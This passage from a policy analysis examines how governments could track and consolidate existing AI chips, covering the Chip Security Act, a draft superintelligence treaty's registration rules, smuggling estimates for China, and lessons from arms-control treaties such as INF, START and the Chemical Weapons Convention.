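Mobile phones are a partial precedent. Every phone has a unique identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen devices. That works because a phone is of little use without a network. An AI chip can train a model for months without any connection outside the building, so blocking its connection would achieve little.

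Nobody has a complete register of the chips already sold. Nvidia knows which server assembler or distributor it supplied, but its records may not show where the chips went next. To build a register, a government would have to collect sales records from each company in the supply chain and ask current holders to fill the gaps. Warranty claims and repairs would provide some serial numbers, since a holder must identify a broken chip to get a free replacement.

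Keeping the list current requires someone to report each later sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. CSET worries that responsibility would become unclear as chips change hands. It recommends that one body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, track every chip's intended location and report any chip that is somewhere else. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers.

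### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Cotton introduced it, covered only future shipments. Later versions go somewhat further. Huizenga (2026) offered one in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House of Representatives' annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country under an American arms embargo, or to another country that the department names.

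The rule covers advanced chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers that contain them. Instead of timed replies, the mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, or a periodic statement from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it still controls and can account for all its chips. The department may also accept other methods that give it significant confidence.

American export law counts a change of user or use within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 would therefore need a security mechanism if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, but not if the owner kept it for the same use.

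A separate, broader clause would allow the department to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", including chips that left the United States years ago, and to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The accompanying power to demand information is narrower, since it applies to companies involved with a chip "being exported". Lawyers could disagree about whether it would let the department make Nvidia or a reseller hand over old sales records.

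| Chip | Effect of the June 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Exported after the rule takes effect | Needs a security mechanism |
| Already abroad, then sold or put to a new use in the same country | Needs a security mechanism at that point |
| Already abroad and staying with the same user for the same use | No mechanism needed, but the department may verify and record its ownership and location |
| In the United States | Not covered |

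The last row excludes most of the world's AI computing power, and American officials have little practical access to the chips in China. That leaves about 18% of the total, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in countries where the act could work as intended. The act's supporters want to stop chips from reaching China, so they have little need to track chips in the United States. A government that wanted to limit computing power in general would need a different law.

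The bill does not direct the department to require changes to a chip's physical hardware, or a mechanism that hinders how the chip works, such as a kill switch. These clauses limit only what the bill orders, and the department would keep its other export-control powers. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when they find signs of tampering, after a reasonable time to repair the fault. The department could also waive the requirements if foreign chips outside the rules were becoming serious competition.

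As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act, but it looked likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three chip measures in the defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one of the three. Negotiators had not published the final text, so its wording may differ from the June version.

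If the bill becomes law this month on the June timetable, the rule is due by December 2027. At recent growth rates, most of the computing power in use when the rule is issued may come from chips that suppliers delivered while the department was writing it.

### What industry and other critics object to

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," when they discussed the technical details. Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

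Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require some customers to use a location tool. The association's argument about testing is stronger, because no regulator has tried such a system against determined smugglers. Even if timed replies proved unworkable, the bill would let companies rely on audits or statements.

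Security is harder to settle. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, published in November 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the act would create a new target for attackers and that attaching it to the defence bill has cut short the debate. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal the models or data on it. It adds that chip companies already collect more intrusive data about their customers. This reply addresses privacy better than security, because any code that responds to outside messages can contain a flaw, however little information it is meant to reveal, and the same update would run on a very large number of machines.

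Built-in tracking might also push foreign customers towards chipmakers that do not require it, according to CSIS. The waiver is meant to deal with this, but the department could use it only after competing chips were available in quantity.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the version that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic". With enough warning, a holder could move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason. The department could require surprise audits in its own rule, since the bill does not prevent them.

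## How could states find and gather chips that nobody is tracking?

Remote location checks work only if a chip's owner lets it reply. Governments would have to search for the other chips, then move them to declared facilities or register them where they are if the site is suitable. So far, this kind of chip consolidation has only been proposed. Most of the world's AI computing power looks fairly easy to find because a small number of very large sites hold it, but finding the rest and convincing a rival state that nothing is missing looks much harder.

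### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Readers who reject that goal may still need the plan's methods. Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI development as to stop it.

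The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep running existing models, but further training of them would have a separate limit. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. States would also restrict research that makes training much cheaper, and could respond to violations with measures from sanctions to physical disruption. A technical body would keep the records, under an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

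Article V deals with the chips that already exist:

1. It covers any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on one job.
2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state finds the covered clusters on its territory, gathers them into declared facilities and submits a register. The register lists each cluster's location, its chips' type, number and serial numbers, and how they connect.
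3. Each state updates its register at least every 90 days.
4. A state gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the move.
5. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise an owner could write off a chip and quietly repair it.

Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. The owner of a small cluster above the threshold might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Clusters at or below the threshold could stay outside the system.

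Scher and colleagues think inspectors need regular physical access, not just a list, because owners could probably defeat the monitoring features in current chips. They estimate that trustworthy features will take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors can cover a few hundred sites far more easily than tens of thousands.

### Why the line is at 16 chips

The figure of 16 comes from the time a cluster would need to reach the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 calculates with 8-bit numbers and achieves half its peak speed, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them manage 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so:

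- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

A thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, while 16 would take about two years. The 16-chip threshold therefore allows small experiments but makes a banned run impractically slow. It also exempts nearly all hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce.

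The line would not stay adequate by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, five H100s could do after one year what 16 can do now, and two could after two years. Barnett cites estimates that range from threefold to sixtyfold. Because methods improve, the treaty restricts research as well as chips. If the research limits failed, the chip limits would weaken quickly.

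Newer hardware also makes the threshold stricter in practice. An owner needed three standard eight-chip H100 servers to cross it. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips equals about 2.5 H100s, so a single eight-chip B200 server now exceeds it. A government would therefore have to find more owners.

### Which tools find which clusters

Scher and colleagues start with the largest clusters because these could complete a banned run soonest and are the easiest to notice. The table combines their timetable with the tools they rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory. The power figures assume 700 watts per H100 and leave out cooling.

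| H100-equivalents | Deadline | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | Most useful tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 70 MW | Compulsory reporting, sales records, satellite images, inspections, interviews |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | 7 MW | The same |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 700 kW | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 70 kW | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, paid storage, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
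| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 11 kW | Compulsory reporting, paid storage, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

On the first day, officials would go to every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly to stop anyone from removing chips. Such sites need large buildings, heavy cooling and their own electrical substations. Satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. Other industries use as much electricity, so inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

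These signs are weaker for clusters of about 1,000 chips, whose power use would not stand out in an industrial district. Investigators would rely instead on several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies, and on interviews with people who build, cool and repair data centres. Hundreds of firms may have sold or serviced a cluster of this size, so investigators would have several chances to hear of it.

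When a stock has fewer than 100 chips, the best approach is often to persuade its owners to come forward. A government could offer them cheap electricity in a monitored facility, or buy the chips. It could also watch repair shops and pose as a buyer or seller. Informants might help find stocks of any size, and the draft would offer them asylum and protection from retaliation. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes paying them, on the model of a US securities programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties.

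Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to gather every covered cluster, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for the smallest, those with 16 to 100 chips. Two years seems more realistic, given that Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult below 100 chips. But they acknowledge that it also gives owners time to split up or hide their clusters.

A foreign government checking the results would have fewer tools. It could not run sting operations on another state's territory, and it might see only samples of the sales records. It would depend more on satellites, power data and whistleblowers, such as people who work at a cluster the state is hiding. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for this purpose at every cluster size.

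### Why a few sites hold most of the capacity

The timetable works only if large clusters hold most of the computing power. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which small items are common and large ones are rare but account for much of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that clusters become five times as numerous each time their size falls tenfold:

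| Cluster size | Number of clusters | Total capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250,000 | 13% |
| 100 | 1,250 | 125,000 | 7% |

Inspecting the 60 largest clusters would cover 80% of the capacity with visits to 4% of the sites. The 1,250 smallest would take most of the work and add only 7%. If there were instead ten times as many clusters at each step down in size, every size would hold a quarter of the total capacity, and the early deadlines would achieve much less.

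The evidence for the real pattern is good for large clusters and poor for small ones. The curve comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled public information on about 500 systems, an estimated 10–20% of world capacity. It included a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one when it opened, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100s. The curve's lower end, where hiding is easiest, is therefore largely an extrapolation. The data also omit systems that their owners kept secret. More recent evidence supports the upper end, since the 86 sites on Epoch AI's map hold about 44% of the total.

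The curve measures shares, and even if it is accurate, a small share of chips can be dangerous, as with exempt chips. If 1% of today's stock escaped the search, those chips would be enough for about 50 clusters of 10,000, each able to exceed the treaty's limit in little more than a day.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for, because their sales records lead to a shell company or a false destination. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. By 2025, its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

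CNAS reached that figure by simulating two routes. In one, shell companies in third countries buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, place large orders and send part of each order on to China. Separately, the researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

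Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the broadest estimate, calculating the total from both ends of the trade. The first calculation starts with chips that left the legal market. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them in two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. It lowers the reported total to account for doubtful claims, then raises it on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

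The second calculation starts with sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, for a total of about 700,000. Together, the two calculations give a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of all AI computing power in China.

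Other published figures are similar. Tavenner, writing for CSET, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. This fits the figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI puts the number of physical chips at 466,000 and many of them were more powerful than an H100. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Epoch AI's vendor figures draw on CNAS's work and an analyst at the ChinaTalk newsletter also started from CNAS's estimate to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents.

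Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but the records don't show which chips the servers contained or who bought them.

The main uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators have missed. The true total is twice the documented one if they have detected half of all smuggling, and ten times as large if they have detected a tenth.

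The Chinese government could probably find many of these chips if it wanted to. Selling them is legal within China, and Epoch AI estimates that about 82% pass through dealers, who have to make themselves known to customers. The United States would have more trouble checking a Chinese register, because the range of its own estimate would be more than a million H100-equivalents wide. A register that left out hundreds of thousands could still look plausible.

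### What could defeat the plan

The draft depends on cooperation between the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough about superintelligence to agree to it. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging the locations of large data centres. Without an agreement, the American government could still inspect the chips on its own territory, which provide most of the world's AI computing power. It would have little reason to restrict those chips if China's remained unrestricted.

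Cooperation could also fail after both states signed. The draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in each country. Both governments could also use their own intelligence services, but neither could enter a suspicious building in the other country without permission.

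Barnett expects some states to refuse to let foreign inspectors see chips at military sites, and thinks some might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, which makes it more acceptable to governments but also easier to cheat on.

Developers might also avoid large clusters. In some forms of decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of a model for many steps, then exchanges a compressed summary of the changes with the others. The sites communicate rarely, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That was about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, and Epoch AI did not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade.

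This is less reassuring for the draft, because its ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the largest runs. The biggest active network in Epoch AI's survey sustained about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would reach 10²⁴ in 13 days. On the draft's assumptions, matching that speed would take about 900 H100s, or 56 clusters of 16. Epoch AI reports that spreading training from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If that trend continued, 56 sites would need a little over twice the computation to produce an equally good model, so the run would still take only about a month.

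The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so a network spread across several sites would be illegal without registration. It would be hard to detect, since each site would look like a legal one. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the 16-chip line or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a network would produce. Each measure would intrude on more people, and skilled operators might disguise the traffic.

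Epoch AI's reported growth rates imply that the stock of chips has more than doubled since the institute published the draft in November 2025. Much of the new capacity has gone to a few large companies whose sites are easy to find, so the early deadlines might still cover most capacity. The later deadlines would take more work to meet, because the number of small clusters has probably grown too. Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is rising fast, and considers widespread dispersal close to irreversible.

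Chinese-made chips are even harder to trace through records. American officials can compare China's register with Nvidia's sales, but for Huawei's chips they would need records that only China could supply. The treaty's factory inspections would help track future production, but not chips Huawei has already delivered. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that manufacturing limits and unreliable software still hold Chinese chips back. Those weaknesses matter most in the race to train the largest models. A thousand H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would be enough to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the work took several times longer than on Nvidia's.

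### A register among allies

A lighter plan would leave chips where they are and not need China's consent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the United States and its allies, which together control the supply of the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity, and a shared register would track it from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks a basic version could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last four are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, so their reports could bring a large part of the existing stock into the register without a search.

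The register would also record who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be accountable, which would give every seller a reason to check its buyers. Inspectors could audit the register at random. If 2% of registered chips were missing, a random check of 150 chips would find at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The audit would not show where missing chips had gone, and it could not detect chips that had never been registered.

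States would have a reason to join because members would eventually refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries without approved safety rules. Belfield argues that this threat would stay effective because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. That is true for a company trying to build the world's best model, but obsolescence matters less to someone who needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, for which chips from 2022 are good enough.

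China would probably not join, so its smuggled and domestically made chips would remain outside the arrangement. Belfield also acknowledges that the arrangement would reward smuggling, increase tension with China and divide countries by whether they are allowed advanced chips. It would still be much easier to start than the draft treaty, and its records could be used to check declarations under any later treaty. Barnett recommends that governments begin tracking existing chips now and steer small buyers towards renting computing power from the cloud, so that fewer small clusters are built.

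## What does arms control show about stocks that existed before a treaty?

No government has yet collected AI chips under a treaty, but governments have used treaties to deal with existing weapons for a century. Where treaties required destruction, states eventually destroyed almost all the weapons they had declared, and the problems came from undeclared ones.

| Method | Treaty | Existing stock | Outcome |
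|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five navies' largest warships | 70 named ships kept and the rest scrapped; lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Counted reductions | INF Treaty, 1987 | 2,692 missiles | All destroyed within three years |
| Counted reductions | START I, 1991 | About 18,400 warheads in 1994 | About 11,500 by 2001 |
| Declaration and destruction | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from 1997 | 72,304 tonnes declared | All destroyed by July 2023 |
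| Legal cut-off | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states' nuclear weapons | Exempt, with no date for giving them up |

### Scrapping by named list

The Washington Naval Treaty limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the most powerful weapons at sea. Its text lists the 70 ships that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could keep (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in the series Foreign Relations of the United States). The first three had to dispose of every other capital ship they had built or were building. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a slide presentation, puts the total to be scrapped at over 1.6 million tons.

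The treaty defined scrapping in detail. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to strip each condemned ship of its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, and of either its side armour or its engines. Within 18 months it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship they kept but, with a few exceptions, could not change the main guns. They could not transfer any warship to a foreign navy.

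Negotiators of the Washington Naval Treaty had to bargain over individual ships. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes how Japan objected to scrapping the *Mutsu*, which had entered service a few weeks earlier and which schoolchildren had helped pay for. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. Any cut-off date for chips would invite the same argument over chips a country had just bought.

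The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. But any member could end the treaty with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. The treaty also capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead of battleships. Nvidia responded similarly to a limit that covered only the most powerful chips, by making slower ones for China.

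### Counting missiles under inspection

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It began with a baseline declaration, a shared list of the covered missiles, their characteristics and their locations. Inspectors started checking the list 30 days after the treaty took effect in June 1988. The Federation of American Scientists counted 117 American baseline inspections at Soviet sites and 34 Soviet ones at American sites. According to the State Department (2001), the two countries had eliminated "all declared systems" by the May 1991 deadline.

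The list of declared sites also limited the search. The head of the American inspectors said in remarks published by the National Academies that he could visit only the 133 sites on the list and examine only the types of missile that the treaty covered.

Before signing the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had given 72 of its SS-23 missiles to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which the treaty did not bind. In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had destroyed its SS-23s. It had eliminated 239, so the declaration left out nearly a quarter of the 311 missiles now known. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, told fellow members of Congress that the others came to light five months later, when East Germany announced that it was destroying some. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that those two governments were still resisting American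 pressure seven years later. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the last missiles of this kind in Europe outside the treaty were not eliminated until 2002, and governments made that decision themselves.

Destroying the old missiles under the INF Treaty did not prevent a new stock. Inspections ended in 2001, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department accused Russia every year from 2014 of violating the ban. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

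START I reduced long-range nuclear weapons without banning them. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged baseline figures in September 1990, according to Bleek, and the treaty took effect four years later. The State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001) shows American warheads falling from 8,824 to 5,949 and those of the former Soviet Union from 9,568 to 5,520 by the December 2001 deadline.

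Negotiators counted warheads by "attributing" them to missiles and bombers. They agreed how many warheads to count for each type of missile, then counted the missiles, which are much larger and easier to see. This method left out warheads in storage. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way by attributing eight to each server of a known model and opening a few servers to check.

START I also led to something like chip consolidation. When the Soviet Union broke up, its long-range weapons were in four countries. Belarus sent its last 16 missiles and their warheads to Russia in November 1996, according to FAS's *START-1*, and by 2001 Kazakhstan and Ukraine had none left either. Removing the weapons took years of negotiation, even though everyone knew where they were.

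### Declaring and destroying chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The original deadline was 2007, and the convention allowed extensions to 2012. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which had declared nearly 30,000, missed both dates. Russia finished in 2017. The United States had its deadline extended a few times (Nayan, 2023, *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*) and destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023. The OPCW verified the destruction of 358 tonnes in 2023, half a per cent of the world total (OPCW, 2024).

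Safe disposal of nerve agents and mustard gas is slow, expensive and unpopular with people who live nearby. Destroying chips would not involve that delay, since a shredder can destroy one in seconds.

On the day the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that treaty members had declared. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the treaty. Among members, Syria's declaration was the main problem. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW inspectors then found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that many countries accused Syria of keeping secret stocks and using them. Most of the inspectors' questions were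 still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Nobody could say what share of all chemical weapons the declared stocks represented.

### A cut-off date, and an argument about what came before it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a cut-off date of 1 January 1967 and recognised five nuclear-weapon states, which promised to negotiate on disarmament but could keep their weapons. India first tested in 1974, so it could have joined only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. Many governments still resent the permanent division the cut-off created between states.

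Reactor sales to Pakistan show how a cut-off can fail. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, may sell reactors only to states that accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites, and Pakistan does not. When China joined in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and said an existing agreement entitled it to build another. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*, several accounts agree that the group accepted the second reactor but no later ones.

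China then agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, for $2.375 billion according to The Hindu. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that a Chinese spokesperson said a 2003 agreement between the two countries covered them. Critics in India and the United States replied that China had not listed the reactors among its commitments when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) notes that the United States had by then persuaded the group to exempt India, which made it awkward to insist on strict rules for Pakistan. Both reactors were running by 2017.

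A chip rule could have the same weakness if it exempted existing contracts. Cloud companies often order chips years ahead, and a loosely worded agreement might cover almost any later delivery. Exempting only chips already delivered, identified by serial number, would avoid disputes over which deliveries a contract covers.

### Proving that nothing is missing

Nuclear inspectors call a state's declaration correct if the state has what it listed, and complete if it left nothing out. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, former officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recall settling on these terms in the early 1990s. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed places and counting, but to check completeness they must look for evidence of things the state didn't list.

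The research group VERTIC (2021) describes the South African case as the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material a country had produced outside international inspection. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. They used highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. By September 1991 South Africa had melted the uranium down and returned it to the civilian nuclear authority. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, it then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA but did not mention the weapons.

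Inspectors could weigh the declared uranium. To find out whether there had been more, they calculated a material balance: the uranium-235 that entered the enrichment plant should equal the amount in its products and waste. The sums did not match. The plant had left about 370,000 kg of waste uranium, and its managers had measured this poorly because it was worth little. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the figures. The waste contained 0.456% uranium-235 on average, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Doubling that error to get the usual 95% range gives:

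2 × 0.00071 × 370,643 kg ≈ 526 kg of uranium-235

Cochran estimated that the plant's whole output would have been enough for 12 simple bombs, or about 55 kg of uranium-235 each. The measurement error was therefore equal to the uranium-235 in more than nine bombs. Cochran inferred from a South African statement that the actual gap was smaller, at 88 to 105 kg, which is enough for one bomb but not quite two.

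The inspectors instead used the plant's operating records to work out how much it could have made. The records covered equipment breakdowns, electricity use and the uranium going in and out. International rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but it had kept about 15 years' worth. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, apart from a few samples. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, tested these for signs of recent forgery. An inspector then reconstructed the plant's history with a hand calculator and, according to a second PNNL interview, estimated its output before learning what South Africa had declared.

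IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported the first results within a year. It found no evidence that anything was missing from the declaration, but noted an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium balance. Inspectors had also visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a metal building with a concrete floor and found no sign of nuclear testing. In March 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed the weapons programme, and inspectors learned that Vastrap contained two shafts for underground tests. Nobody had used the shafts, so the earlier finding was accurate, but the inspectors had visited the site without discovering its purpose.

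The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially after four more visits to study the records, and that it was now "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have produced. Inspectors revisited the main sites in 2004, and the IAEA formally concluded only in 2010, 19 years after the declaration, that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

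Some gaps remained in the account of South Africa's programme. The country had no records of the ordinary and depleted uranium it had supplied to the weapons programme, or of how it had dismantled its first device. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that the exact size of South Africa's enriched uranium stock is still secret. The IAEA also lost most of its own files. Kelley, who was one of the inspectors, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that a clerk destroyed some of the surviving records in 2009.

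Even this qualified result needed unusually good conditions, most of which inspectors in Syria lacked. All the weapons material came from a single plant, which had kept far more records than required, and by 1993 the government was offering inspectors access to any place at any time.

### What carries over to chips

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium, since they have serial numbers and come from a few companies. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold far more precisely than South Africa knew how much uranium was in its waste. Inspectors could do the same kind of balance for chips by comparing the number that suppliers shipped to a country with the number on its register.

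Waste would again be the weak point. Suppose suppliers have shipped a million H100s to a country, which registers 850,000 and reports that owners scrapped the other 150,000. If a tenth of the chips reported as scrapped still work, 15,000 are missing from the register. In a single cluster, those chips could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than a day. The draft requires inspectors to certify a chip's destruction, but that rule cannot resolve doubts about chips that owners discarded before the treaty.

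South Africa's experience suggests that governments could take an inexpensive precaution now by requiring chipmakers, resellers and data centres to keep their sales, repair and disposal records, whether or not they ever agree a treaty. American export rules have traditionally required companies to keep records for five years, so companies could begin discarding records of H100s sold in 2022 as early as 2027. The SS-23 case suggests that a declaration should list the chips a country has sold or given to others as well as those it still holds.

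The largest difference between arms control and AI chip rules is who owns the existing stock. The treaties dealt mainly with weapons that belonged to the governments that signed them, while private companies own most AI chips. A government would therefore first need a domestic law that bound those companies, and would probably face lawsuits and demands for payment. Civilian buybacks are a closer guide to that part of the problem.

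Most chips also do ordinary commercial work, so few governments would destroy them as they destroyed missiles. South Africa's uranium is a better model, because the country kept it for peaceful use under inspection and made some into reactor fuel and medical isotopes. But while inspectors can check that uranium is still there, with chips they would also have to check what the chips compute.

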